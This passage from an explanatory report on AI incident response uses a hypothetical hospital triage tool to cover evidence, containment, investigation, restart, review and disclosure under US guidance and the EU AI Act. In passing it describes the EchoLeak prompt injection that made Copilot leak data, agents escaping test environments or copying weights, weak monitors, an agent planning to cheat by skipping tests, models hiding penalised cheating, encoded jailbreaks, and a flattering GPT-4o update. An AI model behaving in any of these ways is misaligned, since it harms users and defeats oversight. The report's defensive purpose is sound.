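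The hospital can keep its own log even if the laboratory retains nothing, so the conflict is narrower than it looks. The hospital already holds the patients' notes and has staff and rules to protect them. It could encrypt the log, let few people open it, and delete entries after a fixed period unless an incident triggers a hold. It could also store a reference to the exact version of each patient's record instead of another copy. These steps reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it. The retention period remains a compromise, since a hospital that deletes entries after six months will have lost the earliest evidence of a fault that takes a year to notice.

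### The US practices on evidence and shutdown

NIST, NSA and CISA include both evidence collection and containment in the "respond" stage of their voluntary guidance. Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity, wording that allows measures short of switching off a whole system.

Hale (2026), in the trade-press summary *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, joins preserving evidence and containment with "then", which suggests that evidence always comes first. The agencies number the practices in that order but want organisations to consult all ten continuously, so the numbers probably don't set the order in which to carry them out. NIST's older cybersecurity guide, outlined in Saylor Academy's *NIST SP 800-61*, puts choosing a containment strategy before gathering evidence. A strict rule of evidence first would be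 dangerous with an agent that is copying data out of a network, because the copying would continue while records were collected.

Both practices depend on preparation, where the guidance is more specific:

- Organisations should write a control policy that sets out the intended response to defined scenarios, and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically.
- They should build mechanisms that can rapidly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity after an incident or a near miss.
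- They should find and restrict the channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. Shutting down the original achieves little if a copy is running elsewhere.
- They should set criteria and severity scores for control incidents, and hold drills.

An automatic block takes effect before anyone can start collecting evidence, so the evidence has to come from monitoring that was already running. Practices 3 and 4 cover that monitoring and its security. As a preparatory measure, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computing environments used for only one task. This limits what an agent can leave behind for the next task, but it could make practice 5 harder, because an organisation that deletes the environment afterwards also deletes the evidence in it unless it has sent the logs elsewhere.

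Johnson reports that the guidance also encourages companies to adopt "shut down policies" for taking a model or test offline, and to involve executives more personally in pausing or restarting a project once those executives know the risks. This can conflict with automatic blocking if a company needs an executive's decision before it can use the block. It is sensible to let software or a duty engineer stop an agent within seconds, since a mistaken stop wastes some computing time. Executives can then decide whether the wider project pauses and when it resumes, because a mistaken restart can repeat the incident.

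### The EU rule against altering the system

Article 73(6) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate without delay after a serious incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. The high-risk category covers uses in which errors can seriously damage people's health, safety or rights. The provider must not perform any investigation that "involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes of the incident" until it has informed the competent authorities of that action.

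Without the rule, a provider could quietly correct its tool overnight and say the next day that it works, and nobody could show that it had been faulty.

The rule could delay an urgent fix only if it is read broadly. It covers investigations, and a company that withdraws an update purely to protect patients is arguably not investigating. Even then, the provider must inform the authorities but need not wait for their approval, so the software company could send a notice at 2.00 p.m. and restore the old version at 2.05.

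The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which it put out for consultation in September 2025, takes a broader view. Any change that could negatively affect the assessment counts as an alteration that the provider must notify, and the draft gives three factors for recognising one:

- whether the change affects components directly involved in the incident, for example through a software update, a hardware replacement or a new configuration;
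- whether it affects the availability of data that investigators need, for example by overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- whether it affects the ability to reconstruct the sequence of events, for example by modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's commentary, describes these as changes that could make later analysis unreliable. On this reading, a rollback requires prior notice even when its only purpose is to stop the harm, because it reconfigures the component that failed. Adding a filter or withdrawing a permission may require notice too. Telling nurses to ignore the rankings doesn't require notice, and neither does suspending users' accounts, as long as the logs survive. A full shutdown is harder to classify because it leaves the software unchanged but could disable the monitoring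 tools.

The draft states no exception for emergencies. It does not explain what a provider should do if it cannot quickly work out which authority to inform, which could happen when the affected hospitals are in several countries. A cautious company might make its engineers wait until its lawyers have identified every authority. If that took four hours and the hospitals kept using the tool, it would produce 60 more wrong rankings.

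The hospitals can prevent most of those errors themselves. Article 73(6) binds the provider, so a deployer may stop using the tool at once. Under the draft, however, a deployer that cannot reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, takes on the provider's obligations. These would presumably include the duty to inform the authorities before any such alteration. A hospital is unlikely to alter the tool's software, but its IT department might well reinstall it.

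So the rule need not delay the response by more than a few minutes if the provider has prepared a notice and a list of authorities, and if deployers can work without the tool in the meantime. The danger is greatest where only the provider can stop the harm, as with an agent that runs on the provider's own computers. In that case, the provider should immediately cut the agent's access and preserve its state, which is containment under the plain wording of the article. The Commission could remove the remaining doubt by allowing emergency changes before notice, as long as the provider first saves a complete copy of the system wherever it can and informs the authorities straight afterwards.

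## How is the cause found, and when may the system go back into use?

Once responders have stopped the harm and copied the evidence, investigators can look for the root cause while managers plan the restart. NHIMG, an industry site about the accounts and keys that software uses, advises keeping separate timelines for stopping an incident, reconstructing it and fixing the control that failed. It warns that many security teams find an intruder's route only when the same pattern sets off a second alert.

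### The investigation, step by step

The first task is to build a timeline. Wallace and Burnett want the initial record to include how the problem was discovered, when it began, whether it is continuing, and whether the system is paused, rolled back or still running. The hospital's timeline should start well before Wednesday's injury, and even before Monday's update, because the first harm that anyone notices may not be the first that occurred. Suppose the laboratory's release history shows that it replaced the model on the previous Friday without changing the product's name. Both that replacement and Monday's update are then possible causes.

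Wallace and Burnett also want investigators to form a preliminary theory of the cause. The theory helps them decide which records to collect, but they can become attached to it, so they should write down at least one rival explanation and what would rule it out. One such explanation is an attack. IQT divides the causes of AI incidents into unintentional ones, such as data drift and user error, and intentional ones, such as poisoned training data. The two kinds can produce similar outputs, so Amazon Web Services tells customers to document in advance how each system degrades and where an intrusion could look like normal behaviour.

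Next, engineers try to reproduce the fault on a copy of the system with the same model version, settings and inputs. A single rerun proves little, so they compare error rates over many stored cases. They also need correct answers to compare with, which experienced nurses could provide by ranking the cases. The nurses should not see the tool's ranking or the patient's outcome, because early signs look more obvious to someone who knows the patient was later injured. Agents are harder to test because engineers must also recreate the tools, files and web pages the agent used. Engineers should use dummy accounts for this, since rerunning the PocketOS agent with its real key, for example, could have deleted the restored database.

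Engineers then change one factor at a time. Suppose the company runs the same 1,000 cases through each combination of instructions and model, and gets these invented results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 21 errors | 22 errors |
| New instructions | 23 errors | 50 errors |

Neither change does noticeable damage alone. An engineer who tested the new instructions only on the old model would wrongly clear the update. Testing one change at a time is therefore a good start, but engineers must also test combinations, and ten separate changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. OpenAI may have met this problem in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites the company's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination.

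The experiment also helps separate the trigger from the underlying condition. The combination of new instructions and new model explains the rise from about 2 per cent to 5 per cent, but not the 21 errors that occurred with the old versions of both. If most of those errors involve older women with unusual symptoms, the underlying condition is something every version shares, perhaps a shortage of such patients in the training data.

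Finally, investigators check similar systems. The company may use the same instructions in a tool for walk-in clinics, and other companies may have built products on the same model. Checking these systems can identify more people at risk, and it also tests the explanation. If the combination of instructions and model caused the fault, other products with both should show it, and products with only one should not.

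### A framework for incidents involving agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published in August 2025, gives a more systematic list of places to look for causes. It draws on the study of human error, including a scheme that sorts the causes of aviation accidents into four levels, from the airline's organisation down to the unsafe act. The table describes the paper's three classes of cause.

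| Class | What it covers | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and "scaffolding", the software around the model | A security scanner misses malicious instructions hidden in a tool |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A customer-service agent hits a limit on database queries and gives generic advice |
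| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks part of a payment system and plans a duplicate |

The word "cognitive" describes observable mistakes, and the paper does not assume that agents think as people do.

Investigators need three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. The most widely useful items in the logs are the agent's outputs, actions and reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer), because they can help identify causes in all three classes. Details of the tools mainly help identify contextual factors.

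The paper separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators. A report can contain redacted logs, the exact version of the system and basic facts about its tools. The company should keep the complete logs, a history of changes, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For a severe incident, investigators may need access to the model itself, perhaps at the developer's premises.

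The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was scaffolding that caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor was an attacker's email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because public information doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Clearer labelling of untrusted text would help fix the first error but might do little for the second. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders would need the logs, reasoning traces and change history to judge how well.

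The paper acknowledges that its list of causes is incomplete, especially for particular industries, and that its account of cognitive errors is general because research on how agents work is at an early stage. It also notes that no secure system exists for sharing sensitive incident data, that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it, and that doubts about liability discourage companies from reporting fully. Official guidance is also unfinished. More than 400 people took part in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) in May, and the institute still lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

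The framework is best used as a checklist of possible causes. It helps an investigator avoid overlooking one, but it doesn't rank them or set a standard of proof. The EchoLeak analysis relies entirely on public information.

### How certain can a causal claim be?

Claims that a model's instructions caused an incident are the easiest to test. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. Engineers can check such a claim by running a copy of the system with and without the change.

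Claims about training are much harder to test. To prove that a shortage of older women in the data caused the triage tool's errors, the laboratory would have to train a second model on data with more older women and keep everything else the same. Few companies would pay for that after one incident. Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a single comparison might be misleading.

Investigators can get evidence with less effort by reading the model's reasoning trace. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's trace included a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research showing that a trace does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A trace can suggest an explanation, which investigators should then test by changing the input or the system.

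An investigation report should therefore state how confident the investigators are in each causal claim. The software company can be nearly certain that the new instructions and new model together raised the error rate, because restoring either the old instructions or the old model lowers it. The training data is only a plausible explanation for the remaining errors.

### Three kinds of repair

Engineers can repair the system itself by adding a filter, rewriting the instructions, correcting the documents it retrieves or retraining the model. The software company can rewrite instructions in minutes. Retraining may take the laboratory weeks, and the company may have no right to demand it.

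Many incidents also require changes to the organisation, such as narrower permissions, better testing or more staff. If the software company never tests its updates on older women with unusual symptoms, retraining the model will not prevent the next update from harming them. At PocketOS, a better model would help little if the next agent could still find a key that deletes the live database. Limiting what the key can do protects the company whichever model it uses. xAI could repair Grok by deleting a sentence from its instructions, but the problem could recur if one employee can still change the live instructions without approval.

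Patients whom the tool has already ranked wrongly still need help, even if the tool and the company's management improve. Remedying the harm means finding these patients, correcting any decision that still affects them, and compensating them for irreversible losses. The hospitals may need to call back patients with untreated heart conditions, and the woman with permanent heart damage may need money for care and lost income.

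The repaired tool can help with the search. Suppose the company reruns the 40,000 stored cases, and the new version gives 3,000 patients a much higher priority than before. Doctors can read those 3,000 files first. They should also check a random sample of the other 37,000, since the new version may still miss some patients the old one missed. The hospitals should call the patients most obviously at risk without waiting for the rerun or the review.

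The ten US practices include coordinating with affected parties, but none is devoted to compensation or to correcting past decisions. The opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The omission is understandable in voluntary guidance about training and evaluation, but a hospital that copied the ten practices would have no plan for its injured patients beyond contacting them.

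### Why a fix for one prompt may not generalise

Suppose the company adds a sentence to the tool's instructions telling it to treat an older woman who is grey and sweating as urgent. Engineers re-enter Wednesday's notes fifty times, and the tool ranks the patient correctly every time. This shows that the new sentence works for those notes, but not that it will work if the next nurse writes "pale and clammy", uses the medical term "diaphoretic", or writes in Spanish.

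Such failures are well known. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a study in which models refused harmful requests in plain text but complied when the researchers encoded the same requests as strings of letters and digits. In another study it cites, models succeeded at tasks in English but failed at them in other languages. Changing the model itself carries different risks. Some direct edits to a model's parameters make it worse at other tasks, and penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

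The company should therefore test a range of related cases, with different wording, symptoms, ages and languages, and withhold some of them from the engineers who design the repair. If the tool makes an error in a proportion p of such cases, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. To be 95 per cent confident that the tool fails fewer than one such patient in 100, the company needs about 300 different cases without an error. For one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble those of future patients, which is hard to ensure when the symptoms are rare and varied.

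### What to show before a restart

When to restart depends on the incident. According to Google's guidance on recovering from attacks, a company may restore a critical system almost immediately after a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a service with traffic. But restarting the triage tool that quickly could cause the same harm again.

Under NIST's previous guide to cybersecurity incidents, as summarised in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61*, responders should confirm that systems work normally, fix the weakness that allowed the incident and consider closer monitoring for some time afterwards. Working normally is a poor standard for the triage tool because it misranked 2 per cent of patients before the update. It would be better to require that patients do at least as well with the repaired tool as with nurses ranking by hand, both overall and in each group known to be at risk.

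The first tests to run are regression tests, which rerun cases the system used to handle correctly to check that the repair has not broken anything else. The company should permanently add the cases from this incident to the test set, so that every later update has to pass them.

A trial on limited traffic can then reveal problems that did not appear in the stored cases. The tool might first rank patients in the background, with nobody acting on the results, and then go live at two of the thirty-one hospitals while nurses check every ranking. Those two hospitals see about 770 patients a day. If a remaining fault affects one patient in 2,000, a one-day trial has only about a one in three chance of including an affected patient, and a week-long trial has a 93 per cent chance, though the nurse still has to recognise the error.

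The earlier rule for stopping the tool also applies to restarting it. With the same invented values, restarting it at every hospital is worthwhile once the chance that the fault remains falls below 20 per cent. A trial at two hospitals exposes only about a fifteenth of the patients, but all thirty-one hospitals benefit from the results. So a trial can be worthwhile when a full restart is not, as long as the nurses' checks protect the patients in it.

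Closer monitoring needs an error limit that the company sets in advance, because otherwise a manager who wants the tool back can explain away each error as it comes in. Suppose the company decides to stop the tool again if 14 or more of the first 400 checked rankings are wrong. The two hospitals could check that many in about half a day. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the chance of a false alarm is about 3 per cent. If the rate is back at 5 per cent, the chance of missing it is about 6 per cent.

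One named person should approve the restart, so that nobody can assume someone else checked the evidence. A meeting is also useful because it brings out objections. In a training scenario, Salesforce's *Recover from Network Incidents* describes one in which the security chief, the system's owner, IT operations, compliance and a legal adviser review the evidence, confirm the restoration steps and decide whether the system is ready. For the triage tool, the approver could be an executive at the company and, at each hospital, the senior emergency doctor, who should be free to refuse even if the company considers its tool repaired.

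### US practice 7

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has one practice for the recovery stage: practice 7, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity". As worded, developers should both check that the limits on an agent hold and make them stronger than before. Strengthening them matters because, in a control incident, an agent has already breached the old limits.

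Practice 7 concerns containment, so developers could follow it without knowing why the agent misbehaved. That is reasonable for an agent in a test environment, where strong enough limits can prevent damage whatever the cause. Containment would not be enough for the triage tool, which did its damage through the rankings it was supposed to produce.

Verification could draw on the preparatory practices. Before putting the controls into use, developers should have both people and AI systems try to defeat them, but should use AI testers only where their stray actions could not harm critical systems. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and faulty settings.

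Monitoring after the restart is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. According to Johnson, the guidance warns developers not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor their agents. Yet Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers rely almost entirely on such systems because of the volume of data. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that developers tightened their controls quickly after that summer's escapes from test environments, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the technology. Before restarting the system, a developer could plant harmless violations and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors miss half, the developer needs tighter limits on the agent or more people watching it.

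### The review

After the restart, a review examines why the safeguards failed. It should record the timeline, the causes and how confident the reviewers are in each, what people knew when they made their decisions, and which safeguards worked. At the hospital, the nurse's judgement worked on Tuesday, but her discovery did not lead anyone to stop the tool before Wednesday's injury. The hospital may have had no quick way for a nurse to report a suspicious ranking. Google recommends having dedicated note takers during the recovery so that the team can trace and correct its own mistakes.

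Each action from the review needs an owner, a deadline and some evidence of completion. Tracking successful repairs is part of the procedures in CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which cover US civilian agencies. For the triage tool, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Owner | Deadline | Evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
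| Let nurses report a suspicious ranking directly to the duty manager | Hospital's head of nursing | One week | A practice report that reaches the manager within ten minutes |
| Test every update separately on each group of patients at risk | Company's head of testing | Before the next update | Published error rates for each group |
| Require notice of any change to the underlying model | Company's head of purchasing | Three months | A signed contract with the laboratory |

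The review should also correct the risk assessment. Suppose the company had assumed that the tool misranked one patient in 200, and now knows that the old version misranked one in 50. It must replace the estimate and reconsider every decision based on it, such as letting hospitals use the rankings without human sign-off. It must do the same for its other products that use the model.

Open Exam Prep's *Incident Training Testing and Evaluation* (2026), a study guide for security managers, states that a review is meant to fix root causes, not assign blame. The practical case for this is strong. The engineer who shortened the tool's instructions knows why the change seemed safe, but may keep quiet for fear of dismissal. Dismissing the engineer would also leave in place the process that let an untested change reach thirty-one hospitals.

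But an injured patient has a legitimate claim to know who was responsible, and a company could avoid answering by calling its review blame-free. Candid notes from the review may also help the patient's lawyers, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague.

Aviation deals with this conflict by separating the two inquiries. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts may admit its investigators' factual reports. In US healthcare, a 2005 law protects safety analyses that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations, but not the underlying medical records. A review of an AI incident could protect staff members' candid explanations in the same way, but not the logs, the timeline or the test results. Protection from blame should cover honest mistakes by individuals, and exclude anyone who hid evidence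 or knowingly ignored a danger. It should not reduce what the company owes the patient.

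## Who has to be told besides the regulator?

AI laws mostly direct incident reports to authorities, but five other groups may also need to know: organisations that use the system, outsiders whose systems it touched, people it harmed, developers whose products share the weakness, and the public. For example, if software puts a patient in the wrong place in a queue, she can claim what the company owes her only if she knows about the error. She doesn't see the ranking, so she depends on the hospital to tell her.

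### Organisations that use the system

Deployers should hear first because they can stop the harm at their own sites. They need to know which version has the fault, when the fault began, how to recognise it and what to do in the meantime. They can act on this without knowing the cause. If the software company takes 24 hours to confirm the fault before warning the other thirty hospitals, the tool will misrank about 350 more patients there, at the earlier rate of 15 extra errors an hour across all thirty-one. A mistaken warning might take up half of one nurse's time for a day at each hospital. Once engineers know more, the hospitals need a second notice with the dates, versions and patient groups to search for in their records.

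The EU's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems, a category that includes emergency triage tools. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Because Article 20 covers only suspected breaches, a provider that believes its tool complies might conclude that it doesn't have to warn the other hospitals.

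A provider may also not know who uses its product. The developer of an open-weight model, for example, has no list of users. The laboratory in the hospital's case knows the software company but not the hospitals, so it has to warn them through the company. If nobody at the company reads email at night, a warning sent then won't reach the hospitals in time to act on it that night. Contracts can require each party to name an emergency contact.

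### Outsiders whose systems an agent touched

An agent can harm an organisation that never chose to use it. NIST, NSA and CISA give examples that need not involve a computer break-in, such as an agent operating physical equipment without authorisation, contacting outsiders or making financial transactions. An affected organisation needs to know when the agent acted, which accounts it used, what it read or changed, and whether it obtained keys. A bank could then try to reverse a payment, and a company could revoke a stolen key and search for anything the agent left behind. They need this information while the developer is still investigating, because their own logs may soon expire and the developer cannot close accounts on their systems.

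Notice is often late because detection was late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, most of which had passed before the company knew what its model had done. A deadline that ran from discovery would have shortened only the time between detection and notice.

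Practice 8 of the US agencies' voluntary guidance, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", covers outsiders affected by an incident. It belongs to the "report" stage, which is listed last, after recovery, so a developer that followed the list strictly in order would tell a victim only after restarting its own agents. Practice 2.3, a preparatory step, recommends channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information. These channels could help developers detect incidents sooner, because an organisation that receives a strange message or payment may notice it before the developer does.

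Parnes's complaint that the guidance leaves victims exposed is largely fair. The agencies wrote it for developers, evaluators and deployers, not for a company whose network someone else's agent has entered. That company gets a contact point and a promise of coordination if the developer chooses to adopt the practices, but it cannot insist on either. The agencies point out that a control incident at the developer can also be a cybersecurity incident at the affected company. The company can therefore follow ordinary cybersecurity guidance, which helps it secure its network but not find out what the agent was doing there.

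### People harmed by a decision

An injured person needs a plain account of what happened. The hospital should tell the patient that a tool helped to rank her and probably ranked her too low. It should also tell her which symptoms to watch for, where to get a check-up, and how to see her records and seek compensation. Patients who may still need treatment should get a phone call, while those whose delay did no lasting damage can get a letter later.

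The hospitals should use the doctors' review of the files to decide which of the 40,000 patients to contact. The tool ranked about 38,000 of them correctly. If the hospitals wrote to everyone, many of those 38,000 would worry for no reason, and some would return to an already crowded emergency department.

The EU's AI Act contains no general duty to tell people that a faulty system has injured them. Two of its articles come close:

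- Article 26(11) requires deployers of many high-risk systems to inform people that the system is helping to make decisions about them. The patient would learn that a tool ranked her, but not that it ranked her wrongly.
- Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect her. She has to ask, and few people ask about a fault they have no reason to suspect.

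A provider can describe a victim to the authorities in detail without telling the victim anything. The law firm act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, lists what providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report under the EU's code of practice, including the harm and "the victim or affected group".

The other AI laws are similar. Vietnam's Article 12 directs notice of a serious incident to the authority. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Japan's AI Promotion Act, also from 2025, imposes no duty to notify victims.

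Data-protection law is much stricter. Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation responsible for personal data must tell people about a breach without undue delay if it is likely to result in a high risk to their rights and freedoms. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the measures taken in clear, plain language, and name a contact. The organisation does not have to notify people if the data were unreadable to outsiders, for example because of encryption, or if later measures have removed the high risk. If individual notice would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. If the organisation has not notified people, the authority can order it to do so.

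If a thief stole an unencrypted laptop holding the notes of all 40,000 patients, the hospitals would almost certainly have to tell every one of them, even if nobody ever misused the notes. But Article 34 doesn't apply when the tool misranks 2,000 patients and one suffers permanent heart damage, because the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, and the misranking didn't involve one. China's Personal Information Protection Law similarly requires notice to individuals only when their information is leaked, altered or lost, and not if the organisation's measures have effectively prevented harm.

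The difference arises because an organisation can usually list the people in a stolen file, but may need weeks of medical review to find out whom a wrong ranking harmed. That difficulty justifies a later notice, and perhaps a narrower one, but it doesn't justify withholding notice from a patient once a doctor has identified them as harmed.

Other laws sometimes require organisations to tell the people affected. In England, healthcare providers have a duty of candour. After certain safety incidents, whatever the cause, they must tell the patient what they know, apologise and follow up in writing. In an incident involving AI software, the duty would bind the hospital but not the software company. A job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment tool is unlikely to have comparable protection.

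### Developers with the same weakness

Other developers need enough technical detail to test their own systems: the kind of input that causes the failure, the conditions under which it appears, and any repair that works. In the hospital's case, the most useful fact would be that the new instructions failed only in combination with the new model. Another company that had tested its instructions on the old model could then repeat its tests on the new one before anyone was hurt. It doesn't need the patient's name, the hospital's name or the full text of the instructions.

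Near misses are worth sharing too. Hoefer argues that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas accidents show what failed once, and reports that the US guidance creates channels for reporting both to the three agencies. These reports help other developers only if the agencies pass the warnings on, and NIST still lists sharing incident information as future work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but a small company that builds hospital software is not a member.

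### The public

Practice 10 is to "Share Information Publicly". The public usually doesn't need to be told within hours, unless the people at risk are unknown, as when a model is open-weight or the laboratory has already deleted the patients' records. A public warning is then the only way to reach them, and it should include who may be at risk and what they should do.

In other cases a later and fuller report is more useful. According to Hoefer, evaluators can use such records to find real behaviour to test for, insurers to see which controls reduce risk, and courts to tell foreseeable failures from new ones. If a company reports only that it "identified and resolved an issue", the report serves none of these purposes. It would need to include the number of people affected, the causes, how certain the company is of each cause, and what the company changed.

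Microsoft tells responders to communicate transparently because an AI failure puts trust at risk as well as the technology. Protecting trust is a good reason to disclose a failure that people would find out about anyway. But a company whose errors look like ordinary decisions may reasonably expect nobody to notice them, and saying nothing may better protect its reputation. Self-interest is therefore a weak reason to disclose the faults that outsiders are least able to detect.

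### Reasons for silence

Liability is the most obvious reason for a company to stay silent. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew and when, could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. But silence can also add to a company's liability. If the software company knew on Wednesday and warned nobody until Friday, patients harmed on Thursday would have a stronger claim than those harmed on Wednesday. Experience in medicine suggests that companies may overestimate the legal risk of disclosure. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s, new claims and lawsuits fell, though researchers could not show that the policy caused the fall.

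Lawyers may also advise silence to protect legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. Sharing a privileged report with outsiders can end the protection. In US law, privilege protects what an engineer told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A company can avoid much of the conflict between disclosure and privilege by writing a factual account that it expects to share and keeping legal advice in a separate document.

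Trade secrecy justifies withholding some details from competitors, such as training methods or the full instructions, but it is hardly a reason to withhold anything from a patient, because she needs to know what happened to her, not how the model works.

Temporary secrecy is most justified when attackers could exploit an unrepaired weakness. Security researchers usually tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before they publish. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before the researchers described it publicly. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the triage tool's fault, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that the tool misranks older women, while a nurse who knows it can save a life. A company that cites security as a reason for silence should be able to say who would misuse the information and how.

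### Making disclosure easier

Staged disclosure lets a company warn people before it can explain the incident. The EU's reporting template for general-purpose models uses this approach for authorities. The initial report covers what the provider knows and records what is missing, regular updates follow, and the final report contains the root cause. act legal describes this as a duty to report what is known, and would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Notices to other audiences need the same label, so that a hospital doesn't mistake a first guess for a finding. For the triage tool, the stages might look like this:

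| When | Who hears | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday afternoon | Software company and laboratory | The suspected injury, the version in use, a request to stop deleting records |
| Wednesday evening | The other thirty hospitals | The suspected fault, the patients most at risk, advice to rank by hand |
| As soon as doctors identify them | Patients who may need treatment | What happened to them and where to get help |
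| Once tests confirm the trigger | Other companies that use the model | The faulty combination and cases for testing it |
| After the repair | The public | The causes, the number of people affected, the changes made |

Companies can use confidential channels to share technical details they will not publish, and a trusted body can remove the company's name before passing the warning to others. Companies may still fear that sharing with competitors breaks competition law or gives up legal privilege. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed both fears by exempting certain exchanges between companies from antitrust law and preserving privilege for information shared with the federal government. But Congress gave the law an expiry date, and it covered cyber threats and defences, so it would not have protected a warning about a triage tool that failed without an attack. Confidential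 sharing can also do harm if a company tells its peers in private and regards its duty as done. Confidentiality should cover how the system failed, but it should never be used to keep people who ask from learning that they were harmed.

Stating that a report is not an admission of fault removes a smaller obstacle. The European Commission takes this position on reports about general-purpose models, though act legal doubts it will hold in practice. Even if it does, the patient's lawyer could still try to use the facts in the report, such as the date the company learned of the fault. Similarly, under English law an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The hospital can therefore apologise on Wednesday without waiting to learn whether the tool, the update or the crowded department caused the delay.

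## What does European Union law require after a serious incident?

The European Union's AI Act makes it mandatory to report and respond to serious incidents, but most of these duties have no practical effect yet. The duties for high-risk systems, such as the hospital's triage tool, begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

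### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date the EU postponed them, because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The postponement is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It moves three sections of the Act's Chapter III to later dates:

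- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive fields that Annex III lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I).

Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus sets no new date for it. Sources therefore disagree about when it starts. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026, and the briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats that date as the start for every remaining provision that the EU did not postpone. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates instead.

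The central bank's reading is more convincing. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in a postponed section. Article 73 therefore binds no one until Article 6 applies. Article 20, which requires providers to correct faulty systems, and Article 26, which requires deployers to stop using them, are also in a postponed section.

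Many existing systems will stay outside the rules even then. If the software company sells its first copy of the triage tool before the start date, the rules will cover the tool, including later copies of the same design, only after a significant change to that design. It is debatable whether an update like Monday's, which rewrote the tool's instructions, is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

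The Commission's guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft only on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its consultation page, *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka, writing after the Omnibus, still lists a draft. Some passages in the draft have dots where examples should be. The draft is useful evidence of how the Commission reads the Act, but a company that bases its procedures on it may have to change them.

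### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
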